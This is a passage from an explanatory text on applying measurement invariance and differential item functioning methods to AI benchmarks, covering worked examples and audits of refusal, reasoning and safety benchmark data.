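Researchers disagree on these numbers. Meade, Johnson and Braddy, in *Power and sensitivity of alternative fit indices in tests of measurement invariance*, found that a much stricter CFI limit of 0.002 worked well in their simulations. *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (2026) allows the CFI to change by almost 0.02 at the metric step. A drop of 0.005 would fail under the first limit but pass under the second.

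### Simulated men and women

*In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* ran the full sequence of invariance tests on answers from a language model. In one of its four studies, GPT-4o-mini answered a 25-item questionnaire about confidence with digital technology while playing 153 men and 178 women. The CFI was 0.954 when loadings and intercepts could differ between the two groups, 0.953 with equal loadings, and 0.932 with equal intercepts as well. Each step added 19 constraints, but chi-square rose by 37 when the loadings were made equal and by 273 when the intercepts were.

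The final drop of 0.021 is about twice the limit of 0.010 that the researchers set. They acknowledged "limited evidence for scalar invariance" but still counted their hypothesis of invariance across gender as supported. By their own rule, they could fairly compare how confidence relates to other traits among the simulated men and women, but not the two groups' average confidence.

The table compares this result with the other three studies, a comparison of real and simulated people, and a survey of real people from *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026).

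| Questionnaire and groups | CFI, free model | CFI, equal loadings | CFI, equal intercepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital confidence, simulated men and women | 0.954 | 0.953 | 0.932 |
| Awareness of climate change, simulated men and women | 0.827 | about 0.82 | 0.640 |
| Shame and guilt about using AI, simulated men and women | 0.993 | 0.995 | 0.994 |
| Anxiety about AI, simulated men and women | 0.972 | 0.970 | 0.967 |
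| Digital confidence, real and simulated people | 0.953 | 0.937 | 0.906 |
| Support for military AI, people in nine countries | 0.982 | 0.980 | 0.965 |

The two questionnaires that passed easily were new, and the researchers had built them from GPT-4o-mini's answers. This may have helped them pass, since the items were chosen to suit how the model answers. The climate questionnaire fitted badly at the configural step, so its later results mean little.

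The survey on military AI shows that the result of an invariance test can also depend on the factor structure. With a single factor for all military uses, the CFI fell by 0.015 at the scalar step, which is more than the usual limit allows. With separate factors for lethal and non-lethal uses, it fell by 0.009, just within the limit.

In the GPT-4o-mini studies, one model produced all the answers, so the groups compared are its simulations of men and women. The results are not evidence about whether different model families, such as GPT and Claude, share a unit or a zero point on a refusal test. The researchers also concede that repeated draws from one model aren't like answers from independent people, which may undermine the usual statistical tests.

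### Yes/no and rating items

Many safety evaluations record only whether a model refused. To apply factor analysis to such items, researchers assume that a hidden continuous response lies behind each answer and that the model refuses if this response exceeds a threshold. A five-point rating has four thresholds, one between each pair of neighboring categories.

Scalar invariance then means equal loadings and thresholds. Researchers can also test the thresholds before the loadings, as *Assessing evidence of measurement invariance of the Mental Health Inventory* does.

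However, equal loadings and thresholds don't guarantee equal refusal rates. Suppose a prompt has a loading of 1 and a threshold of 1 in both families, so a model refuses when θ + ε is greater than 1. The random error ε has a standard deviation of 1 in family A and 2 in family B, perhaps because family B's refusals depend more on incidental details of wording.

| Trait level | Refusal rate, family A | Refusal rate, family B |
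|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 31% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 84% | 69% |

If most models have a trait level near 0, family B looks stricter. If most are near 2, it looks more permissive.

Tse, Lai and Zhang (2023) concluded in *Does strict invariance matter?* that comparing groups' average scores on yes/no or rating items requires strict invariance, which includes equal error variances. A refusal rate is an average of yes/no items, so scalar invariance alone doesn't justify comparing the refusal rates of two model families.

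Comparing estimated trait levels is somewhat easier. Scalar invariance is enough for items with three or more categories, but yes/no items also need equal error variances, or a model that correctly allows for unequal ones. In one simulated example with 1,000 people and a true difference of 0.2, three of the seven items had unequal error variances. With yes/no items, the difference was significant in a model that allowed for those unequal variances, but not in the average scores or the scalar model. With five-category items, the scalar model was sufficient.

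### Comparing two individual models

Evaluators often want to compare two particular models rather than two families. Scalar invariance means that models with equal traits have equal expected scores, but an evaluator has to infer the traits from observed scores, which is a different problem.

*Beyond Scalar Invariance* (Sočan, 2026) showed that two people from different groups can have the same total score but different expected trait levels, even when scalar invariance holds. Any score contains some random error, so the best estimate of a person's trait lies between their own score and their group's average. If one group has a higher average, its members get a higher estimate for the same score.

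The size of this effect depends on the test's reliability, ω (omega), which is the share of the variation in total scores that comes from the trait. If ω is the same in both groups and their average trait levels differ by κ, the two estimates differ by κ(1 − ω). With κ = 0.5 standard deviations and ω = 0.80, the difference is 0.10. With ω = 0.99, it is 0.005.

The effect should therefore be small for long, reliable benchmarks and matter more for short tests. Sočan's example was a ten-item resilience questionnaire with a reliability of 0.79 among more educated people and 0.84 among less educated people. The bias exceeded 0.2 standard deviations only for total scores of 12 or less out of 40.

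### When only some items fail

A few faulty items needn't rule out a comparison. Under *partial invariance*, most items keep equal loadings and intercepts, while the faulty ones get separate values in each group.

For example, suppose five tasks each have a loading of 0.10. Family B scores 0.05 higher than family A on four of them and 0.15 higher on the fifth. The average gap is 0.07, which suggests a trait difference of 0.07 / 0.10 = 0.7 units. If the fifth task gets its own intercept in each family, the difference is estimated from the other four tasks and is 0.05 / 0.10 = 0.5 units. The evaluator then has to report the estimated traits or drop the fifth task from the score, because the raw average still includes family B's extra 0.10 on that task.

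This correction assumes that the four tasks that agree are the fair ones. If only the fifth is fair, the true difference is 1.5 units. We can't tell from the scores which tasks are fair, so someone has to look at the tasks and how the graders score them.

Searching for faulty items by hand becomes impractical with many groups, since 50 groups form 1,225 pairs for every item. The *alignment method* automates the search. It starts from the configural model and sets each group's average and variance so that the loadings and intercepts differ as little as possible between groups. It is designed to leave a few large differences rather than many medium ones.

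In the five-task example, a trait difference of 0.5 units leaves one unexplained gap of 0.10. A difference of 0.7 units leaves four gaps of 0.02 and one of 0.08, which add up to 0.16. Alignment would therefore give an estimate close to 0.5 units.

In *IRT studies of many groups*, Muthén and Asparouhov (2014) applied alignment to 17 questions on civic knowledge, asked in 14 countries in both 1999 and 2009. Ordinary tests had rejected both metric and scalar invariance. After alignment, 33% of the thresholds and 11% of the loadings still differed significantly, an average of 22%. This is below the rough limit of 25% that the researchers suggest for trustworthy results, and their simulations also supported comparing the countries' averages.

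They warn that alignment fails when most items share the same bias, because it then treats the biased items as fair and the fair ones as biased. Alignment also needs large groups. In earlier simulations with 60 groups, it gave satisfactory results when each group had 1,000 examinees and at most 20% of the loadings and intercepts were unequal. In Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' collection of safety results, the developer with the most models had 36, so the results of alignment between developers would be far less certain.

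*Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgoeb, Seddig and colleagues, 2023) reviews other approximate methods. One is a Bayesian approach that allows small differences in every loading and intercept. This may be more realistic than assuming that most items are perfectly fair and a few are badly biased.

### Two methods, two verdicts

Even with large samples, conclusions about invariance can depend on the method used. In *A large-scale empirical investigation of measurement invariance decisions*, Baghaei, Strietholt and Christiansen (2026) tested 33 questionnaire scales from ICILS 2023, an international study of computer skills, using data from 132,889 students and 60,835 teachers in 32 education systems.

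With factor analysis, 19 of the 33 scales failed at the configural step, only six reached metric invariance, and one reached scalar invariance. With item response theory, 32 of the 33 passed when all items had the same discrimination, and 31 passed when discrimination could vary between items.

The two methods test somewhat different things. Factor analysis tested a whole model across all 32 systems at once, so many small mismatches could add up to a failure. The other method compared each item's response curve in each system with a common international curve. It can detect an item that works differently in one system, but it doesn't test whether the factor structure is the same across systems.

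The cut-offs also explain much of the disagreement. The item response analysis used the root mean square deviation (RMSD), which measures the typical distance between the two curves. Baghaei and colleagues accepted an RMSD of up to 0.25. For a yes/no item, that would allow a typical gap of 25 percentage points between people in one country and people with the same trait level internationally. Earlier researchers had recommended a limit of 0.10, under which each of the 33 scales would have had at least one faulty item in at least one system.

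The factor analysis, by contrast, used strict limits, allowing the CFI to fall by only 0.004. Of the six scales that reached metric invariance, one also reached scalar invariance. Three would have done so under the more common limits of 0.010 for the CFI and 0.015 for the RMSEA.

Baghaei and colleagues recommend using factor analysis for the overall structure and item response theory for finding faulty items. When comparing AI models, it would also help to report how much the result changes when the faulty items get separate values. In the five-task example, family B's lead shrinks from 0.7 to 0.5 units, which is easier to interpret than a change in the CFI.

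## Questions that treat equally able models differently (differential item functioning)

An item has differential item functioning (DIF) when examinees from different groups who have the same trait level have different chances of passing it. DIF methods examine one item at a time, and some work with far fewer examinees than factor analysis requires. This makes them more practical for comparing AI developers, since most have released a few dozen models at most.

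Total scores can't show whether a test contains questions with differential item functioning (DIF). *Checking Equity* (Martinková, Drabinová and colleagues, 2017), a tutorial on DIF, gives two examples. On a 20-question biology test, 246 men averaged 12.7 and 405 women averaged 11.9, but none of the questions showed DIF. On a simulated test, men and women had identical distributions of total scores, but two of the 20 questions had DIF.

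### Uniform and non-uniform DIF

DIF is uniform if it favors the same group by the same amount at every trait level, and non-uniform if the amount or direction changes with the trait. The amount is measured in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing. In the two-parameter model, uniform DIF is a difference in an item's difficulty b, and non-uniform DIF involves a difference in its discrimination a.

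Suppose an item has a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of 0 in family A. If only the difficulty differs in family B, where it is 1, the DIF is uniform because family B's log-odds of passing are 1 lower at every trait level. The gap in pass rates still varies: it is 15 percentage points at a trait level of −1 and 23 at 0. If only the discrimination differs in family B, where it is 2, the DIF is non-uniform. Family B's pass rate is then lower than family A's at a trait level of −1 (12% against 27%) and higher at +1 (88% against 73%).

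### The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio

The most common DIF method sorts examinees into bands by ability, usually their total score, and compares the groups within each band. Suppose that two families each have ten models in a lower band and ten in a higher band, with these results on one item:

| Band | Family A passes | Family A fails | Family B passes | Family B fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 4 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
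| Higher | 9 | 1 | 6 | 4 |

In the lower band, family A's odds of passing are 4/6 and family B's are 2/8, so the odds ratio is 2.7. In the higher band it is 6. The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio α combines the bands, where N is the number of models in a band:

α = Σ(A passes × B fails / N) / Σ(A fails × B passes / N)

α = (4 × 8 / 20 + 9 × 4 / 20) / (6 × 2 / 20 + 1 × 6 / 20) = 3.4 / 0.9 = 3.8

A ratio of 1 would mean no DIF. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organization, converts the ratio to a scale on which 0 means no DIF:

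−2.35 × ln(3.8) = −3.1

The negative sign means that the item is harder for family B. ETS then sorts items into three classes.

- **A (negligible):** the value is not significantly different from 0, or its size is below 1.
- **B (moderate):** the item fits neither A nor C.
- **C (large):** the size is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1.

A size of 1 corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.53 (or its inverse, 0.65), and a size of 1.5 to a ratio of 1.89 (or 0.53). The worked item is well beyond both limits, but it also has to pass a significance test. If the family made no difference, family A would be expected to have half of the passes in each band, which is 3 + 7.5 = 10.5. It actually has 13. The chi-square statistic, with the usual correction of 0.5 for small samples, is

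χ² = (|13 − 10.5| − 0.5)² / 2.09 = 1.9

where 2.09 is the variance of family A's passes. Significance at the 5% level requires 3.84, so the item goes into class A.

"Negligible" is a misleading name for this result because the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.8 to 17, a range that includes both no DIF and very large DIF. If each family had twice as many models with the same pass rates, chi-square would be 5.0 and the item would no longer be in class A. *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures* (Zwick, 2012) found that the rule for class C often misses DIF even when samples are large.

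The Mantel-Haenszel ratio can also miss non-uniform DIF. Suppose family A passes 4 of 10 in the lower band and 6 of 10 in the higher one, while family B passes 1 and 9. The odds ratios are 6 and 1/6, and the combined ratio is 1. *Applying the Breslow-Day Test of Trend in Odds Ratio Heterogeneity* (Penfield, 2003) added a test for whether the ratio rises or falls from band to band. In the paper's simulations, using both tests together detected DIF well without many false alarms.

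### Logistic regression and difficulty shifts

Bands are crude because models in the same band can still differ in ability. Logistic regression uses the ability score itself:

log-odds of passing = β₀ + β₁S + β₂G + β₃(S × G)

S is the score used for matching, and G is 0 for family A and 1 for family B. A nonzero β₂ with β₃ at zero means uniform DIF, and a nonzero β₃ means non-uniform DIF. If S were the true trait level, the uniform example would have β₂ = −1 and β₃ = 0, and the non-uniform example would have β₂ = 0 and β₃ = 1.

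IRT estimates the trait and the item parameters together, so researchers can report uniform DIF as a difficulty shift, which is the item's b in one group minus its b in the other. This approach is more precise than matching on total scores, but it needs more data. *Checking Equity* recommends 500 examinees in each group for the three-parameter model, which adds a minimum chance of passing to the two-parameter model.

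### Anchor items

A difficulty shift is meaningful only if both groups are measured on the same scale. Researchers establish that scale with *anchor items*, which they assume to be free of DIF.

Suppose a researcher fits an IRT model to each family separately and sets each family's average trait level to 0. The estimated difficulties are:

| Item | Family A | Family B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | −1.5 |
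| 2 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

If items 1 to 3 are the anchors, they are 0.5 easier for family B because its average trait level is 0.5 higher. Adding 0.5 to all of family B's difficulties puts both families on one scale, and item 4 is then 1.0 harder for family B. But if item 4 is the anchor, family B's average is 0.5 lower, item 4 is fair, and each of the other three items is 1.0 easier for family B. As under partial invariance, both accounts fit the data equally well.

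Choosing anchors is therefore circular, because we need to compare the groups' abilities to know which items are fair, and we need fair items to make that comparison. Matching on total score has the same problem, because the score includes any biased items. A common partial remedy, called purification or refinement, is to drop flagged items from the matching score and test again. Zwick found that this helps when most of the DIF favors one group but can make DIF harder to detect when it is balanced between groups. Purification also assumes that the original score was mostly fair.

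IRT comparisons of benchmark translations, such as *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026), depend on anchors in the same way.

### Testing many items

Testing each of 398 items with no DIF at the 5% significance level will falsely flag about 20 of them. A family-wise correction uses a stricter cutoff to hold the chance of any false flag across the test to 5%. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which *Checking Equity* recommends, is more lenient and keeps false flags to about 5% of all flags on average. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with 0.05 × rank / number of items. With 398 items, the cutoff is 0.00013 for the smallest p-value and 0.0013 for the tenth smallest. The method finds the highest rank whose p-value is below its cutoff and flags every item up to and including that rank.

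Even a correct flag doesn't prove that an item is unfair. Briggs, in *Differential Item Functioning*, calls DIF a necessary but not sufficient condition for item bias. *Checking Equity* describes a question about childhood illnesses on a Czech medical school's entrance test. Women did better on it than men with the same overall score. Subject experts thought this was because women there spent more time with children. The faculty kept the question because doctors need that knowledge.

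### How many traits HarmBench measures

Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, used these methods to audit HarmBench, the benchmark of harmful requests. Their data came from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard that combines five safety benchmarks into one score. Four of the five could plausibly measure refusal of harmful requests, but three had average pass rates between 92% and 94%, which leaves little variation to analyze. The fourth, HarmBench, had an average pass rate of 67%.

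The data cover 81 models, the newest about a year old, and 398 items. Of the items, 199 are *standard* (direct harmful requests), 99 are *contextual* (harmful requests placed in a longer scenario), and 100 are *copyright* (requests for protected text). Two language models graded each answer on a five-point scale, and Stewart and colleagues counted it as a pass only if both gave the top score.

They first checked whether one trait could explain the answers, since matching AI models on a single score makes little sense otherwise. They fitted various IRT models to 80% of the answers, predicted the other 20%, and repeated this with five random splits. They measured the errors with log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the IRT model gave to the observed result, so lower is better. The last column converts log-loss back into a probability, the geometric mean of p.

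| IRT model | Log-loss | Typical probability of the actual outcome |
|---|---|---|
| One trait, two-parameter | 0.470 | 63% |
| One trait, one-parameter | 0.330 | 72% |
| One trait, three-parameter | 0.322 | 72% |
| Two to ten traits, items free to depend on all of them | 0.282 to 0.287 | 75% |
| Three traits, one per item type | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven traits, one per harm category | 0.255 | 77% |

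The best one-trait model predicted worse than the three-trait model in all five splits. The result for the two-parameter model with one trait looks unreliable. The reported fit statistics imply that this model fitted even the training answers worse than the one-parameter model, which is a special case of it, so the software probably failed to find the best fit. The conclusion doesn't depend on this model, though, because going from one trait to three also lowered log-loss, from 0.330 to 0.263, when Stewart and colleagues gave all items the same discrimination.

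The copyright trait is the least related to the others. It correlates at 0.45 with the standard trait and 0.60 with the contextual trait, while those two correlate at 0.79 with each other. Stewart and colleagues suggest that whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on whether it memorized the text in training, which has little to do with its willingness to refuse.

Without the copyright items, the two-trait model still predicted better than the one-trait model, with a log-loss of 0.278 against 0.293. This is weaker evidence because the difference is small and the one-trait model was again the two-parameter version that had fitted so poorly on the full data.

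### Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic on HarmBench

Stewart and colleagues then tested each item for DIF between 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models, the only two developers with enough models for the test. They sorted the models into three ability bands and calculated the Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio, with logistic regression as a second check. To set the cutoffs, they simulated 5,000 sets of answers in which no item had DIF.

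Thirteen items exceeded the family-wise cutoff when all models were matched on one overall refusal score, but only one did when models were matched separately within each item type.

| Items, and score used for matching | Flags expected by chance | Flags with a 5% cutoff per item | Family-wise flags | Family-wise flags, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 398, overall score | 20 | 94 | 13 | 17 |
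| 199 standard, standard score | 10 | 27 | 0 | 2 |
| 99 contextual, contextual score | 5 | 16 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 copyright, copyright score | 5 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

Some DIF may remain within the item types, even though the number of flags dropped from 13 to one. With a separate cutoff for each item, the total fell only from 94 to 50, and chance alone would give about 20. These counts may be inflated, though, because models from one developer are not independent examinees.

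The family-wise cutoff also makes moderate DIF hard to detect. It applies to the size of the odds ratio, regardless of its uncertainty. Because OpenAI and Anthropic models pass 87% and 89% of the items on average, many items have only a few failures, and their odds ratios can be very large by chance. Those items probably raise the cutoff for all the others.

### Mixed traits or hidden differences between developers

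One explanation for the drop in flags is that the overall score mixes several traits. Suppose that developer X's models refuse 90% of standard and contextual requests but only 50% of copyright requests, while developer Y's refuse 80% of each. Both developers' models score about 80% overall, so the analysis treats them as equally inclined to refuse. But the odds of refusing each copyright item are 4 times as high for Y's models, and the odds of refusing each other item are 2.25 times as high for X's. These differences can arise even if no item is faulty. Matching X's and Y's models on their copyright scores would remove the copyright flags.

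However, narrower matching can hide real DIF. Suppose X's and Y's models are equally inclined to refuse copyright requests, but the graders mistake Y's habit of paraphrasing for refusal. Y's copyright scores will be too high on every item. An analysis that matches models on those scores compares Y's models with X models that refuse more often than Y's do, so it finds no DIF. More generally, as Stewart and colleagues acknowledge, matching on the items under test can hide any difference between developers that affects a whole category.

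The first explanation probably accounts for most of the 13 flags. The prediction tests found several traits without using any information about developers, and there is a plausible reason for copyright to differ from the rest. But those tests used the same grades, so we can't tell from them whether a separate copyright trait comes from the models or the graders. Stewart and colleagues haven't regraded the answers with HarmBench's original classifier, which would help because flags caused by the language-model graders should change.

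Even with the narrowest matching, in which Stewart and colleagues matched models within each of seven harm categories, two cybercrime items exceeded the family-wise cutoff, or four with logistic regression. Matching within a category is less likely to hide a bias that affects only some of its items than one that affects all of them. These items would be a good place to start reading the models' answers.

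The audit also compared 48 closed models with 33 open-weight ones. The closed models passed 77.6% of items on average and the open ones 50.7%, but no item exceeded the family-wise cutoff, whichever score was used for matching. A 27-point gap in average scores can therefore occur without any item showing DIF at that cutoff. This doesn't prove that the whole gap reflects a difference in refusal, since a bias shared by every item would go undetected here too. When models were matched on the overall score and each item had its own cutoff, 41 items were flagged, about twice as many as expected by chance.

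### People and chatbots

DIF methods can also compare AI models with people. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, 2026) used a 22-question chemistry test that 931 high school students had taken, and the 40 quantitative questions of a university entrance exam with over 4,800 test-takers. Six chatbots, an older and a newer one from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, took both tests 20 times.

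For each question, the researchers matched people and chatbots on their scores on all the other questions, so that the question being tested didn't affect the matching. Logistic regression flagged ten questions on each test, while Mantel-Haenszel flagged 17 of 22 chemistry questions and 29 of 40 exam questions.

The two methods also disagreed about which group the flagged questions favored. Zeinfeld and colleagues took this as a reason to doubt Mantel-Haenszel, but a labeling error is more likely. Mantel-Haenszel flagged all 20 questions that logistic regression flagged, but with the opposite direction every time. Noise would have produced some agreement. The raw pass rates support the logistic regression labels. On chemistry question 16, for example, 92% of chatbot answers and 43% of student answers were correct, although the two groups had similar overall scores. The Mantel-Haenszel table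 lists this question as putting chatbots at a disadvantage.

Zeinfeld and colleagues also ran a placebo check, replacing the chatbots with a random sample of people 50 times per test, so any flag in these runs was false. They concluded that Mantel-Haenszel was too noisy, but by their counts it flagged only about 3% of questions per run, less than the 5% expected from a significance test alone. Logistic regression produced no false flags on the entrance exam, partly because a flag also required a fairly large effect. On the chemistry test, it falsely flagged three questions in more than 10% of runs. Scores on these three were almost unrelated to scores on the rest of the test, with correlations of 0.04 to 0.11. They therefore recommend using logistic regression only on questions where this correlation is at least 0.20.

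Another problem is that the 120 chatbot answer sheets are repeated draws from only six chatbots, which makes differences look more certain than they are. A placebo test with people can't reveal this.

Two chemistry experts looked for patterns in the flagged chemistry questions. The chatbots did better than equally able students on questions that require applying formal rules, such as assigning oxidation states, and on some questions designed to catch common misconceptions. They did worse on questions with diagrams that leave out solvent molecules, on questions that depend on subtle wording, and on a long calculation from gas volume to mass. The experts didn't examine the unflagged questions, which may share some of these features. Half of the chatbots were old versions, so newer models may not have the same weaknesses.

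### Finding patterns without preset groups

An analyst who compares developers will only find DIF between developers. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, used a method that needs no groups. The latent space item response model (LSIRM) places AI models and items on a two-dimensional map:

log-odds of passing = θ + β − d

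Here θ is the AI model's overall ability, β is the item's easiness, and d is the distance between them on the map. Suppose two AI models both have an ability of 1 and an item has an easiness of 0. If one model is 0.5 away from the item and the other is 2 away, their chances of passing are 62% and 27%. The software estimates the positions from the answers, and the researchers then look for what nearby items have in common.

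Luo and colleagues analyzed 1,348 language models on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Within many tasks, items with the same correct answer lay close together. On a task about who is lying, a model called BgGPT got all 122 items with the answer "Yes" right and all 128 items with the answer "No" wrong. Hebrew-Gemma's results were the reverse. The records contain only right and wrong marks, but the simplest explanation is that BgGPT always answered "Yes" and Hebrew-Gemma always answered "No".

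Judging by their names, both models are versions of Google's Gemma. A DIF test comparing Gemma models with another family could easily miss these patterns because they would partly cancel out within the Gemma group.

The researchers next gave each model a separate effect for each of the 41 possible correct answers, such as "Yes", "A" or "7", and removed the average of these effects from that model's score. The median model moved 61 places in the ranking, but some moved much further. A version of Microsoft's Phi-3 and a DeepSeek model differed by only 14 correct answers out of 5,761, yet the Phi-3 model fell from 396th to 814th while the DeepSeek model rose from 344th to 97th.

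These changes depend heavily on Luo and colleagues' requirement that each model's effects average zero over the 41 answers, however many items had each answer. Seventeen of the answers are numbers from a single counting task, which has only 250 items. Removing the effects therefore gives that task much more influence than its share of the items, and DeepSeek passed 61% of the counting items while Phi-3 passed 39%. If the effects had to average zero over the *items* instead, removing them would not move any model. The new ranks show that rankings are sensitive to how much each type of answer counts, but they don't correct the old ranks.

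A second experiment tested whether the scoring method causes some of the pattern. An evaluator can score a multiple-choice question by checking which option letter, or which option's full text, is most likely under the model. Luo and colleagues used both methods with identical prompts on 18 models and 2,399 items from four benchmarks. Items with the same correct answer grouped together more strongly under letter scoring, so the scoring method contributes to the pattern.

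Statistical correction didn't solve the problem, however. Among 17 of the models, the ranking from letter scoring correlated at 0.98 with a ranking from scoring the text without letters. Adjusting the letter scores for answer effects lowered the correlation to 0.88. To rank models on the text of the options, it is better to score the text directly.

### Prompt formats as groups

Groups can also be prompt formats. A University of Washington dissertation, *Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems* (2026), uses this approach with five open-weight models and 6,005 prompt configurations, which differ in features such as the order and formatting of the answer options. The data come from *DOVE* (2025), a collection of more than 250 million prompt variations and model outputs.

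Changing the prompt format can make the questions harder, make the model less capable, or both. If the change affects every question equally, we can't tell from the scores which happened. Comparisons between demographic groups don't raise this problem.

The dissertation's method, PrismEval, separates the general effects of prompt features from shifts specific to individual tasks. For example, if a new format lowers the log-odds of passing by 0.5 on most tasks and by 1.5 on one, the shared drop of 0.5 is a general effect and the extra 1.0 is DIF on that task. In the real data, scores depended strongly on the prompt, and some models were more sensitive than others. Only a few tasks had large shifts of their own, which the dissertation attributes to ambiguity in those tasks.

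Removing a few faulty tasks would therefore not make scores comparable across formats. The differences in sensitivity can also change which model scores higher. If one model scores 70% in one format and 60% in another, while a second model scores 66% in both, each leads in one format. An evaluator could average over many formats, or use only the format that matters in practice.

The grading method may account for much of this sensitivity. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) found that models' scores and rankings were much more stable across prompts when a language model judged the answers than when a simple automatic rule did. The language-model judges agreed closely with human graders. A rule that accepts only "B" marks the correct answer "the second option" as wrong, so a new format that leads a model to answer this way makes the task appear harder. Grading the same outputs with a second method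 would separate these cases from real changes in performance.

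## Comparing across model sizes, task domains and languages

Researchers testing for DIF between two developers give different models the same items. When they compare task domains or languages, they give the same models different items, so the results support different conclusions.

| Design | Example | What it can show | What it can't separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models, same items | Llama and Yi models on one English test | Items that favor one family, compared with the rest of the test | A bias shared by all items from a real difference between the families |
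| Same models, different items | Science and humanities questions | Whether both sets rank the models in the same way | Harder questions from weaker ability in that domain |
| Same models, translated items | Math problems in English and Swahili | Items that became easier or harder, compared with the rest of the test | A harder translation from a weaker grasp of the language, if all items shift together |

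A DIF test needs each item to have a counterpart in the other group, so it can compare model families or translations but not domains. Researchers who compare two domains can still correlate models' scores across them, or check whether the same features make questions hard in both.

Which domain is harder also depends on who takes the test. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* includes Raven's matrices, puzzles in which the examinee completes a pattern. People averaged 81% on picture puzzles and about 43% on puzzles made of text symbols, while the ten language models in the study generally did better on the text puzzles.

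### Model size as a continuous variable

Model families and languages are separate categories, but size is a continuous variable. A researcher could call models above 10 billion parameters "large" and the rest "small", but models with 9 and 11 billion parameters would then be in different groups, while models with 11 and 400 billion would share one. It is more informative to let each item's intercept and loading drift with size:

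x = (τ₀ + τ₁s) + (λ₀ + λ₁s)θ + ε

Here s is 0 for a model with 1 billion parameters and rises by 1 with each tenfold increase in size. Metric invariance across sizes requires λ₁ to be zero for every item, and scalar invariance requires τ₁ to be zero as well. Psychometricians call this approach moderated nonlinear factor analysis.

Suppose a refusal task has a loading of 0.10 at every model size and an intercept of 0.30 + 0.05s, where s is 0 for a model with 1 billion parameters and 2 for one with 100 billion. If both models have a trait level of 1, the smaller scores 0.40 and the larger scores 0.50. The larger model seems to have one more unit of the trait, although the two are equally inclined to refuse.

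Size can also change the trait itself, which invariance allows. If size affects scores only through the trait, each task's score should rise in proportion to its loading. Suppose a tenfold increase in size raises the trait by one unit. Scores on two tasks with loadings of 0.10 and 0.05 should then rise by 0.10 and 0.05. If the second task's score rises by 0.09, the extra 0.04 suggests that the task's intercept changes with size.

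Some apparent drift is an artifact of how a test works. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* analyzes MMLU, which has four-option questions on 57 subjects. For each of 1,000 models, the researchers measured how steeply accuracy on science and math questions fell as the questions required more reasoning steps. Guessing gives even the weakest model about 25%, so its accuracy has little room to fall. More capable models seemed to lose more accuracy, with a correlation of −0.77 between ability and slope, but simulated answers with no such tendency produced a correlation of −0.90.

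When the researchers included guessing in the response model, a small effect remained. A one-standard-deviation increase in reasoning depth lowered the log-odds of success by 0.30 for an average model and by 0.39 for a model one unit higher in ability. Because each question's depth is fixed, this is algebraically equivalent to deeper questions discriminating less between models. A question can discriminate poorly and still work the same way for every group.

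### Safety scores that track capability

Safety scores often rise with general capability, and there are at least two possible reasons. Suppose a test of social bias has the following expected score, where θ is a model's freedom from stereotyping and c is its reasoning ability:

expected score = 0.40 + 0.10θ + 0.10c

If two models both have θ = 1, the one with c = 0 scores 0.50 and the one with c = 2 scores 0.70. A researcher who assumes that the test measures only θ will wrongly conclude that the more capable model is less biased. Alternatively, the score could depend only on θ, and more capable models could really stereotype less. The score correlates with capability in both cases, but comparing models of different capability is misleading only in the first.

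Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, studied this correlation across 26 chat models, all long superseded. They standardized the models' scores on each of 12 capability benchmarks, such as MMLU and the math test GSM8K. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of scores that varied most between models. This sum captured 71% of the variance, and they used it as each model's capabilities score.

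Finally, they calculated the rank correlation between that score and each safety benchmark. It was 0.79 for MT-Bench, where language models grade conversations, and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so MT-Bench looked much like another capability benchmark. Ren and colleagues warned that developers could present ordinary capability gains as safety progress, which they called "safetywashing".

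These two benchmarks are weak examples of safety tests, because people naturally prefer answers from more capable models. We also can't tell from the correlation whether a test requires capability or whether developers who build more capable models put more work into safety. It does support Ren and colleagues' narrower point that a rising score on such a benchmark is poor evidence of progress specific to safety.

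### Separating safety from reasoning

Distinguishing these explanations requires looking at many items that depend on safety and reasoning to different degrees. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI, does this with multidimensional IRT, which gives each item a separate discrimination for each trait:

log-odds of passing = a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + d

Here θ₁ is safety, θ₂ is reasoning and d is the item's easiness. If an item has a₁ = 0.2 and a₂ = 1, a model that is one unit lower on safety and one unit higher on reasoning than another has 0.8 higher log-odds of passing.

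Ai2 analysed the answers of 100 open-weight models to more than 34,000 questions from six reasoning benchmarks and ten safety benchmarks. The analysis didn't use labels showing which benchmarks were which, but it found two main dimensions that matched safety and general reasoning. Repeating it from scratch gave the same two dimensions.

The next table shows how strongly some of the safety benchmarks correlate with each dimension. It leaves out the signs because the signs in Ai2's table for safety contradict its text, which says that models with higher safety do better on jailbreak benchmarks.

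| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with reasoning | Correlation with safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | refusing harmful requests | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| WildJailbreak | resisting jailbreaks, answering harmless prompts | 0.14 | 0.90 |
| XSTest | refusing unsafe prompts, answering safe ones | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| BBQ | avoiding social stereotypes | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP | lacking dangerous knowledge | 0.89 | 0.21 |

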